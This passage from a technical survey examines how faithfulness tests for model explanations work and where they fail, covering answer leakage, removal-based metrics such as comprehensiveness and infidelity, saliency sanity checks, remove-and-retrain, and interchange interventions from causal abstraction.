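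These participants predicted the agent itself, while those in Qian and Zhao's study only had to follow a tree. This result is better evidence that people learned something about the policy. Participants predicted much better with the new explanations than with ones based on samples of the agent's past moves, but they had no clear preference between the two, so their opinions were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They also couldn't reliably spot false statements.

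The language model explains the tree's path, so if the tree and the policy use different features, an accurate account of the tree will be a false account of the policy, and the prediction test may not reveal this. An explanation can also be too local. In one set of 20 situations where the engineer or the medic was about to finish its current task, the path contained little about what the agent would do next, and GPT-4 predicted the next move only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues accept that such explanations may not represent the policy's decision process but argue that they can still be useful. That is a fair defence if users only want to know where the agent will go.

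### Explanations that give away the answer

The simplest way for an explanation to help a reader is to contain the answer. If a reader must predict a model's diagnosis from the explanation "this patient has heart disease because her cholesterol is high", the first five words are enough, and the prediction would still be right if the rest were false. This problem is called answer leakage. It makes scores very hard to interpret in forward simulation, where the explanation concerns the same answer that the reader must predict.

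Counterfactual inputs are a good remedy for this form of leakage. The reader already knows the original answer in both conditions, so repeating it adds nothing. But the explanation may still give away the answer to the new question. In one of Hong and Roth's examples about passages of text, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning about the original question included the statement that the passage didn't mention that office. The reader could then correctly predict that the model would give no answer, without learning anything about how the model reads a passage.

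An investigator can look for such cases by showing a reader only the explanation and the new question. If the reader can give the model's answer, the explanation may contain it. Scoring these cases separately shows how much they contribute to the overall gain in accuracy. Suppose explanations give away the answer in 40 of 100 cases, and accuracy rises from 70% to 100% in those cases but stays at 70% in the other 60. The overall gain is 12 points and the normalized gain is 0.40, but all of it comes from the cases where the explanation contained the answer. This check can be too strict, because a reader may also succeed by applying a true criterion from the explanation. Someone still has to read a sample of the cases to tell the difference.

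The description of a counterfactual input can also leak the answer. If the investigator who writes it knows that an edit stopped a behaviour, the wording may hint at that result. Karvonen and colleagues prevented this by having a language model describe each edit without seeing its effect.

### Readers who already know the answer

Kim and colleagues tested explanations of models that predict diabetes, loan risk and reoffending, and found a clear case of prior knowledge looking like a good explanation. A reader had to predict whether a change would raise or lower the model's estimate, so guessing would be right half the time. Explanations from a language model without tools for examining the models scored 0.74, higher than FAX's 0.70. The language model already associated high glucose with diabetes, and the model it was explaining had learned the same association.

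Subtracting the reader's accuracy without the explanation deals with much of this problem, and swapping in another model's explanation deals with more of it. Kim and colleagues also tried making the expert differ from what people would expect, by removing each model's most important feature, such as glucose, and retraining it. FAX's score barely changed, at 0.71. The score of the language model without tools fell, though the paper reports the new score as 0.68 in one place and 0.60 in another. This method requires control over the expert's training, so investigators can't use it on a doctor or a company's finished model.

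None of these remedies makes scores from different readers comparable. A cardiologist may gain nothing from an explanation that would help a patient a lot, and both results are correct. To learn whether an explanation will help patients, an investigator has to test it on people who know about as much as patients do.

### Changes that are too small or too large

The choice of counterfactual inputs can affect whether an explanation seems useful. If the new question is almost the same as the old one, readers can repeat the original answer and usually be right. Hong and Roth's participants often did this, which left little for the explanation to add. Changing only one feature at a time can also hide that a model uses features in combination.

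A large change creates a different problem, because the reader may need facts that the explanation was never meant to provide. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. The new question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader who fully understands the model's method may still not know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

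Mayne and colleagues chose existing dataset entries that differed in at most two features, partly to avoid describing impossible people. An automatic method they tried for comparison had produced an executive on an entry-level salary and a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. The limit of two features is a reasonable compromise, but it affects the score. When they raised the limit from one feature to three and then to five, the normalized gain for Qwen3-32B fell at each step.

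No single distance is correct, but investigators can partly address this problem by reporting the gain at several distances, which shows how far from the original case an explanation remains useful. They also need to report the type of change. In Hong and Roth's study of human readers, accuracy rose by 6 points when the follow-up question added background facts and fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up.

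## Tests that change the input and watch the expert's output

An attribution or a rationale names input features that supposedly mattered to a decision, so an investigator can test it without needing a reader to interpret it. The investigator changes those features, leaves the expert unchanged and records what happens to the output. If an expert supposedly labelled a film review positive because of the word "superb", deleting that word should make the expert less sure of the label.

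There are several ways to carry out this idea, and they can give the same explanation very different scores.

### Removing what an explanation names, or keeping nothing else

Let $s(x)$ be the score, usually a probability, that the expert gives on input $x$ to the answer being explained. If the expert only answers yes or no, $s(x)$ is 1 when it gives the original answer and 0 when it doesn't.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two tests for a rationale $R$. Write $x_{\setminus R}$ for the input without the words in the rationale, and $x_R$ for an input that contains only those words. Then

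$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R).$$

Suppose the expert gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full review, 0.30 without the rationale and 0.85 with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the expert's prediction depended on the rationale. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because a low value means the rationale alone gives almost the original probability.

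An attribution ranks all the words, so an investigator must decide how many of the top-ranked words to treat as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses a similar procedure for images. Its deletion test removes pixels from the most important to the least and plots the expert's probability against the share removed. A good attribution makes the curve fall early, which leaves a small area under it. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good attribution gives a large area. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on what people think should matter. A classifier may recognise a car by the road beneath it, and a test that compares the attribution with a box drawn around the car would then penalise a true explanation.

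These tests use only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also uses the size of the numbers. If $\phi$ is the attribution and $I$ is a change that the investigator subtracts from the input, then

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The term $\phi\cdot I$ is the fall in score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall, so lower infidelity is better. For example, if two on-off features have attributions of 0.3 and 0.2, the predicted fall from switching both off is 0.5. If the score falls by 0.4, the squared error is 0.01.

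Yeh and colleagues showed that which attribution is best depends largely on how the investigator changes the input. If the investigator makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature. If the investigator instead sets one feature at a time to zero, the best attribution is the fall in the score that each removal causes. For a particular mixture of larger removals, Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, are best.

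### An expert with two reasons for one action

Suppose a hospital program calls a nurse if a patient has a fever or a fast pulse. One patient has both, along with a cough, which the program ignores. The program calls the nurse, and several people offer explanations. To test the explanations, an investigator removes a symptom by recording it as absent.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
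|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0 | 0 |
| Cough | 1 | 0 |
| Fever and fast pulse | 0 | 1 |
| Fever, fast pulse and cough | 0 | 1 |

The rationale "fever" has a perfect sufficiency score, because a fever alone is enough for the program to call. It has the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because the fast pulse would make the program call even without the fever. Both scores are correct, but the word "fever" doesn't indicate whether someone meant that the fever was enough for the call or necessary for it.

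Comprehensiveness alone can't distinguish the fever, one of the program's two grounds, from the irrelevant cough. Adding the cough to a good rationale doesn't worsen its comprehensiveness or sufficiency score. A rationale that includes the whole input gets a perfect sufficiency score and usually does well on comprehensiveness too, so investigators should compare rationales of the same length.

Deletion and insertion also detect different mistakes. The table shows how many symptoms the investigator must delete before the program stops calling, and how many they must restore before it starts.

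| Order of importance | Deletions needed (fewer is better) | Insertions needed (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, pulse, cough | 2 | 1 |
| Fever, cough, pulse | 3 | 1 |
| Cough, fever, pulse | 3 | 2 |

The insertion test does not detect the error in the second row, where the cough ranks above the pulse. The deletion test detects it but rates the third row, where the cough ranks first, no worse than the second.

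Infidelity depends on which removals the investigator tries. If the investigator removes only one symptom at a time, the output never changes, so the best attribution gives every symptom zero, as if none had mattered. If the investigator instead removes the fever, the pulse or both, with equal probability, the output changes only when both are gone. The best attribution then gives each symptom $1/3$ and has an infidelity of $1/9$. No attribution can reach zero infidelity, because the two symptoms' values would each have to be zero and also add up to one. An attribution that gives the fever all the credit has an infidelity of $1/3$, the same as one that gives neither symptom any credit.

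The rule "call if the patient has a fever or a fast pulse" agrees with the program on every patient and correctly predicts the result of every removal. Unlike a list of features or a set of numbers to add up, a rule can express "or". In this example, a rule, which is the form of explanation investigators usually score by agreement, is therefore better than any attribution or rationale.

If a fever and a fast pulse nearly always occur together, like savings and income in the bank example, the rule "call if the patient has a fever" will agree with the program almost every time. Changing this patient's record to show no fever would refute the rule, because the rule then predicts no call but the program still makes one. The fever rationale's comprehensiveness score of 0 comes from the same query.

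### Three choices inside every test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements come mainly from choices about what an explanation claims. They describe a faithfulness test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, an assessment rule for which of the expert's responses count in the explanation's favour, and an aggregation rule for combining the results into one number.

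Comprehensiveness, for example, makes one comparison, with the rationale removed, and rewards a fall in the score. Insertion makes many comparisons, rewards a high score in each, and averages the results. Infidelity rewards accurate predictions of the change in the score. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

They also prove that common tests can rank two explanations of the same decision in opposite orders. In their example, the expert's score is 20 when all four features are switched on. Switching off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows three attributions and their results. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale consists of the two features with the highest attributions.

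| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test ranks a different attribution first. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone keep only 1 of the 20 points, because the expert's score depends on combinations of features. Such reversals can occur even when the expert behaves normally, since in this example switching on another feature never lowers the score.

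Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an investigator should justify these choices by the explanation's purpose. This is convincing for the choice between "enough" and "necessary", but less clear for others, such as which value should replace a removed feature. They accept that the choice of replacement value could be part of the claim or only a matter of measuring it well.

### What a refused borrower should learn

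Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the "principal reasons" that a US lender must give in a notice refusing credit. It starts from an approved applicant's profile and switches factors, such as credit history, to the refused applicant's values. It does this in every possible order, averages each factor's effect on the predicted risk of default, and names the factors with the largest averages. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to ranking possible notices by a faithfulness test, so we can ask whether the choices in the test suit the purpose.

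The method requires choosing an approved profile to compare refused applicants with. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on each measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, partly because an official example in the regulations compares refused applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. Comparing a refused applicant with a much stronger one could draw attention to differences that had little to do with missing the threshold.

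How to treat combined effects is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The averaging procedure splits the joint effect, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

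Testing one correction at a time would solve this problem, but it would miss a penalty that applied when *either* factor was bad. Correcting one factor would leave the penalty of 4 in place, so both would score 0, like the fever and the fast pulse. The averaging procedure would again give each factor 2, so it gives the same numbers for an applicant who needs to correct only one problem and an applicant who must correct both.

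Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat combined effects. A sentence explaining how the factors combine would give the applicant more useful advice than either ranking, although the regulations don't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone.

### Where the agreement rate fits

The eight tests that Shanklin and colleagues rewrite apply to attributions and rationales, and don't include the agreement rate. Extending their scheme to the agreement rate goes beyond their argument, but the rate has the same three parts. The comparisons are the test cases, the assessment rule counts matches, and the aggregation rule takes the mean.

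For an expert with two possible actions, this meets the formal conditions in the paper. With more actions, the score for one action doesn't always show which action the expert chose, so the scheme would need to use the action itself. The eight tests also all concern a decision about one input, while a surrogate for a whole model has no single input to start from.

The agreement rate differs most clearly from a test of dependence in the comparisons used. Reversing the savings entries showed that the explanation of the bank's lending program was false, even though the investigator still counted matches and took the mean. An agreement rate on well-chosen altered inputs can therefore test claims about dependence, as counterfactual inputs do for explanations in words.

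None of these tests can check a claim about the expert's steps, because they all use only its outputs.

### Whether the tests agree in practice

*DocXEval* (2026) finds more agreement between tests than the proof that they can disagree might suggest. It compares tests on models that process documents containing both text and images. Sufficiency and several tests based on removing features correlated strongly in how they ranked explanation methods. Infidelity didn't correlate with any of the other faithfulness tests, and it also failed to separate the methods reliably.

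Earlier results were less encouraging. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular tests correlated weakly, and the method ranked highest by one test was often ranked lowest by another. The paper recommends using several tests and reporting where they disagree. That is sensible when nobody has specified the claim being tested. But a lender who knows that a notice should identify useful corrections has a reason to prefer one test to another and shouldn't simply average their results.

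Tests that correlate strongly could share a fault, so the correlation doesn't show that they score true explanations higher. A minimal check is whether they score a serious explanation above a random one. DeYoung and colleagues ran this check on seven collections of texts, comparing random rankings of the words with LIME and with attention, the weights that a network uses to combine information from different words. LIME beat the random rankings on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness in all seven. For film reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random rankings. But LIME had an advantage because it works by deleting words, much as the tests do.

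Attention did less well. On articles about medical trials, it matched the passages that people had marked as evidence far better than random rankings did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But its comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as the random score of −0.001. The explanation seems plausible but not faithful, although the model was poor at this task and removing words had little effect with any method. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the two tests disagreed about whether attention was better than random. It did slightly better on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

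Explanations that emphasise different features can also get nearly the same score on a test. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines networks that plan vehicle routes. Changing the location that an attribution ranked highest altered the network's next decision in roughly half the steps. Three attribution methods scored within 0.02 of each other, even though they emphasised different kinds of features. Burger's surrogates showed the same problem when the test was agreement.

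### When removing a feature adds something else

All these tests assume that an investigator can remove a feature without changing anything else. But every point in an image has some colour, so "removing" pixels means replacing them. Petsiuk and colleagues recognised that the replacement can introduce false evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval patch restored onto a plain background as a balloon. To reduce this problem, they used a blurred background for insertion. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

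The same problem arises with the program that calls a nurse. An investigator could remove a fever by entering a normal temperature, the average temperature of all patients or a blank. If the program treats a blank as a warning sign, it may call the nurse because of the blank, and the test would then measure its response to missing data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a similar effect in medical images, where masking unimportant regions pushed a model towards the answer "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible.

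The score can therefore fall either because the expert has lost information it was using or because the altered input is unlike anything in its training. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) says the main objection to tests on a fixed model is that these two causes are hard to separate. Some researchers respond by retraining the model on altered inputs, but this tests a new model instead of the original expert.

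*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images to measure how much the replacement matters. The replacements included black, noise, average colour and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion changed substantially with the replacement, so someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular method.

They also proved that this happens with an expert that adds up weighted features. Suppose the score is $2x_1+x_2$, with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=5$. Setting the second feature to zero lowers the score by 5, while setting the first to zero lowers it by only 2. But adding a fixed amount to the first feature changes the score twice as much as adding it to the second. Both rankings are correct for the change they are based on, so at least in this simple case, a claim about which feature matters more is incomplete unless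 it includes the replacement used.

Insertion gave more stable rankings, but these may mostly reflect which methods restore a normal-looking image fastest. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and about 80% of its score came from images that would be unusual inputs for the network. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the original image and stays near it for the first few steps.

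### Repairs and what they cost

A good replacement should remove information and leave a natural-looking input. Picard and colleagues found that none of the usual replacements did both well. They instead generate an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the network's output. This improved the trade-off, but creating the image requires access to the network's internals, so the method doesn't work for an expert that investigators can only query.

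Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, propose a repair that only requires querying the network. The networks they study classify graphs, which consist of points joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. An explanation picks out the part of the graph that mattered. In one dataset, a small group of atoms makes a molecule likely to cause mutations, and the correct explanation contains two bonds. In the usual sufficiency test, the network would have to classify those two bonds alone, although it was trained on whole molecules.

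Zheng and colleagues make smaller changes. Let $p(G)$ be the probability that the network gives to the label of graph $G$, and let $E$ be the explanation. They randomly select a share $a$ of the edges in the explanation to remove, written $E_a$, or a share $b$ of the other edges to keep, written $(G-E)_b$. Their two measures are

$$F_+=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(G)-p(G-E_a)\bigr],\qquad F_-=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(G)-p(E+(G-E)_b)\bigr].$$

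With $a=1$ and $b=0$, the measures are the graph versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They are useless with $a=0$ and $b=1$ because the graph never changes. Zheng and colleagues used $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$, which left most of each graph intact.

Zheng and colleagues tested the measures on explanations known to be correct, which they damaged by removing some correct edges and adding wrong ones. The score $F_+$ should fall as the damage increases, so its correlation with the damage should be −1. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the original measure's correlation had the wrong sign in four, while the repaired measure's was between −0.99 and −1 in seven. In the eighth, all the measures ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order. They suspect that the network, whose design was meant for a different kind of task, generalised poorly.

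That failure may also have occurred because the "correct" explanations were the patterns that determined the true labels, and a network may have learned to use something else. A measure could then be right about the network and still conflict with the "correct" explanation. We also can't learn much from the results about unnecessary edges, because Zheng and colleagues compared explanations with the same share of wrong edges added. They acknowledge that an explanation containing the whole graph would still get the best possible score.

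Smaller changes also make it harder to detect backup reasons. Suppose the investigator tests the rationale "fever and fast pulse" by removing each symptom independently with probability 0.1. The program stops calling only when both are gone, which happens 1% of the time, so the average fall is 0.01 instead of the 1 seen when both are always removed. The inputs are more natural, but the investigator would need many more queries to see that the two symptoms together determine the decision.

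### A high score by another route

An attribution can also score well by exploiting the test. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched directly for attributions with high insertion scores. On a standard collection of photographs, their unrestricted search scored 0.729 with one network and 0.849 with another, while the best of 11 existing methods scored 0.487 and 0.566.

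These attributions looked like scattered fragments. When Zhang and McMillan applied the same search to a completely black image, the six networks they tested predicted the requested object in 93% to 100% of cases. The search could evidently create patterns that triggered a prediction without any evidence from a photograph.

They then switched off the internal units that had supported each network's original prediction. The unrestricted attributions kept 79% and 82% of their insertion scores, compared with 36% to 46% for other attributions that had scored reasonably well. The pixels selected by the unrestricted attributions seemed to produce the right answer largely through parts of the network that hadn't been important for the original photograph. Switching off units can put a network in an unnatural state, so this comparison is better for ranking attributions than for showing that any of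 them is faithful.

The unrestricted attributions had the worst deletion scores on these photographs, which was a warning sign. But researchers often combine the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does. Their combined scores would be 0.544 and 0.642, still higher than those of any other method in the comparison, so reporting only the combined score would hide the problem.

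Even ordinary methods can do well on one test and badly on the other. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the original, had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score with both networks.

### Compared with the agreement rate

| | Agreement rate | Tests that change the input |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | What the expert does in a population of cases | How the output responds when certain features change, or when only they remain |
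| Access needed | Recorded inputs and decisions are enough | The expert has to respond to new inputs, preferably with a probability |
| Inputs used | Usually ordinary cases | Altered versions of a case, some of them unnatural |
| Typical false pass | An explanation names a feature that usually accompanies the real one | An attribution names features that affect the output only because the altered input is strange |

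The difference in access matters most for human experts. An investigator can calculate an agreement rate from a doctor's old records, but to measure comprehensiveness, the investigator must ask the doctor about altered patient descriptions. If the chest x-ray is missing from a description, the doctor may want to order one before deciding. Removing a symptom could also make the doctor much less sure without changing a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the investigator would then record no effect.

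When the expert is a program that can answer any number of queries, it makes sense to use both kinds of test and to alter mainly the features that tend to occur together, using values that real cases might have. An explanation that makes a definite prediction for each altered case is easier to test this way than a list of important features, because with a list the investigator has to decide whether "important" means sufficient, necessary or something else.

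## Tests that open, alter or build the expert

Comparing outputs cannot show which of the two divisibility programs added up the digits. An investigator with access to the expert's internals can run other tests. If the expert is a neural network, they can scramble its weights and check whether the explanation changes, or overwrite one value partway through a calculation and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They can also build a network whose steps they already know and check whether an explanation method finds those steps.

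### Scrambling the weights

An explanation can't be describing what a network has learned if it stays the same after that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as pictures of the input. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing learned remained. After each step, they redrew the map and measured its similarity to the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

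Maps based on plain gradients changed a lot when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative values as it traces the gradient back to the image, gave almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps looked very like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without using a classifier. With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in one photograph after several groups of layers had become random, but the correlation between the old and new signed values had dropped to about zero. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted the map as an explanation of the network.

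Later work found that both passes and failures can mislead. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two maps of independent noise have almost nothing in common. The test therefore favours noisy methods such as gradients. A good map may also have to stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the change in output.

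Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed even when every layer was random. The point about lower layers doesn't explain this, but the choice of pictures might. In a photograph of a single bird, a map that picks out the bird may look much the same whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result depends on how the investigator randomizes the weights.

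The same check has exposed a weakness in scores for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features. To score a feature, the investigator has a language model describe what the feature responds to, then measures how well a model can use that description to predict where the feature is active. The result is an agreement score for a part of the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings the scores were about as high for language models with random weights as for trained ones. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens (words or pieces of words), while those in the later layers of trained models were less tied to single tokens. The descriptions of the random models' features may well have been accurate, but the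 high scores did not show that the features reflected anything learned.

Surrogates pass this check almost automatically. If an investigator scrambled the bank's lending program and fitted a new surrogate, the rule would change, so the original surrogate would pass even if it had wrongly named savings instead of income. The check is most useful against explanations that someone could have written without consulting the expert. For example, a language model might explain a diabetes classifier using only facts about glucose from its training data.

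### Retraining without the important features

When a network does worse after a test deletes features from its input, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the lost information or the strangeness of the altered input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR replaces the pixels that an attribution ranks highest with the average colour, in both the training and test images, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. If the new network does badly, the missing pixels probably carried useful information. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each attribution method and each share of pixels removed.

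Removing 90% of the pixels at random from a large collection of photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from about 77% to 0.5%. A network retrained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the original network's drop came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" also reports a test of ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy correctly held until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone. On photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two other methods did far better. One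 averages the squared gradients from many noisy copies of an image, and the other takes the variance of the gradients across such copies.

A more basic problem with ROAR is that it tests a new network instead of the expert. Suppose the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow has an accuracy of 92% on the 100 photographs described earlier. An investigator testing the true explanation would cover the snow and retrain. The new network would have to use the animals' faces, and its accuracy could rise to 100%. An investigator testing the false explanation would cover the faces, and the new network could use the snow and get 92%. ROAR treats lower accuracy after retraining as a sign of a better explanation, so it would rank the false explanation above the true one.

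The shape of the removed area also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, choosing the area at random without using the classifier. The retrained network was right 71% of the time when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28% of the time when they removed one rectangle. They then blurred the maps produced by attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant intended to correct some of ROAR's faults.

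Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. Some of those two methods' apparent advantage may therefore come from the shape of what they remove. ROAR is still a reasonable way to find which parts of an image carry information a network could learn to use, but it is weak evidence about which parts a particular expert uses.

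### Swapping a value inside the network

Testing a claim about a process requires changing the process. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) do this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using a theory called causal abstraction. Under this theory, a simple algorithm accurately describes a network if changing a value in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

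Their introductory example is a network that takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their sum. Suppose one explanation is that the network adds $x$ and $y$ first and then $z$, and another is that it adds $y$ and $z$ first and then $x$. Both give the right output for all 1,000 possible inputs, so both have an agreement rate of 100%.

Each person thinks that a group of neurons, $L$, holds the intermediate sum. The investigator tests this with an interchange intervention. They run the network on a "source" input, (4, 5, 7), and record the activity at $L$. They then run it on a "base" input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activity at $L$ with the recorded values and let the network finish.

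| Explanation | Sum carried over from the source | Number still taken from the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $x$ and $y$ first | 4 + 5 = 9 | $z$ = 3 | 12 |
| Adds $y$ and $z$ first | 5 + 7 = 12 | $x$ = 1 | 13 |

If the network outputs 12, the second explanation is wrong about $L$. The test only works with a source for which the two explanations predict different outputs. Both predict 12 for (4, 5, 6), the source Geiger and colleagues use to illustrate the method.

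Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ after taking $L$ from source $s$, and $H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the matching change to its intermediate value $V$, then over $n$ possible inputs

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}\bigl[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)=H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\bigr].$$

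If $L$ holds $x+y$, the first explanation scores 100%. The second scores 6.7%, because its prediction is right only when $x$ and $z$ differ by the same amount between base and source. The second explanation could still be true of another group of neurons, so an investigator has to search the network before rejecting it completely. The correct explanation may also differ between layers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a small language model trained to add three numbers and compares hypotheses at each layer, including that the model has so far added none of the numbers, two of them or all three.

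*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) fits the agreement rate into the same theory. It treats the fidelity of a method like LIME as the special case in which the explanation has only an input and an output, with no intermediate value to swap.

A network can be right on every input and still fail the stricter test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a tiny network that answers "yes" only when both inputs are on. It has two internal units. The first computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the second computes 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network answers "yes" if their sum is more than 1. The proposed explanation is that the first unit records whether the first input is on and the second unit records whether the second input is on.

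Suppose only the second input is on, so the second unit holds 0.5. The investigator replaces the first unit's value with 0.45, its value when only the first input is on. According to the explanation, both units now represent "on", so the answer should be "yes". But the total is 0.95, so the network answers "no". Such mismatches occur in 6 of the 32 possible swaps, so the explanation has an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25% even though its agreement with the network is perfect.

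Swapping tests also work on larger networks, though seldom with perfect scores. Geiger, Lu and colleagues studied two networks that classify the logical relation between two sentences. They found that the network that was right 88% of the time partly followed the steps of a logical algorithm, while the one that was right 46% of the time showed no sign of doing so.

### Different accounts that pass the same test

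More than one account of a network can pass every swap. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. They considered only two algorithms for this task, each with different steps, and found 159 ways of locating one or the other in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

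Méloux and colleagues also tried the more common approach of first looking for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task alone. Researchers usually judge a circuit by how often its output matches the whole network's, which is an agreement rate. In the same network, 85 circuits matched perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a set of logical steps in an average of 536 consistent ways.

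Such a simple task may exaggerate the problem. Apart from a little added noise, it has only four possible inputs and so only 16 pairs to swap between. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer valid accounts. But larger networks had more, and the researchers found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a different objection, about how the swap is made. A network may spread a value such as $x+y$ over many neurons, each of which also helps to store other things, so investigators often translate the activity into a more convenient form, make the swap and translate back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses a rotation, which is a linear translation. Sutter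 and colleagues proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with language models whose weights were random, even though these models couldn't do the task, which was to identify which of two people named in a sentence was the indirect object. The translation had presumably supplied the structure that the models lacked.

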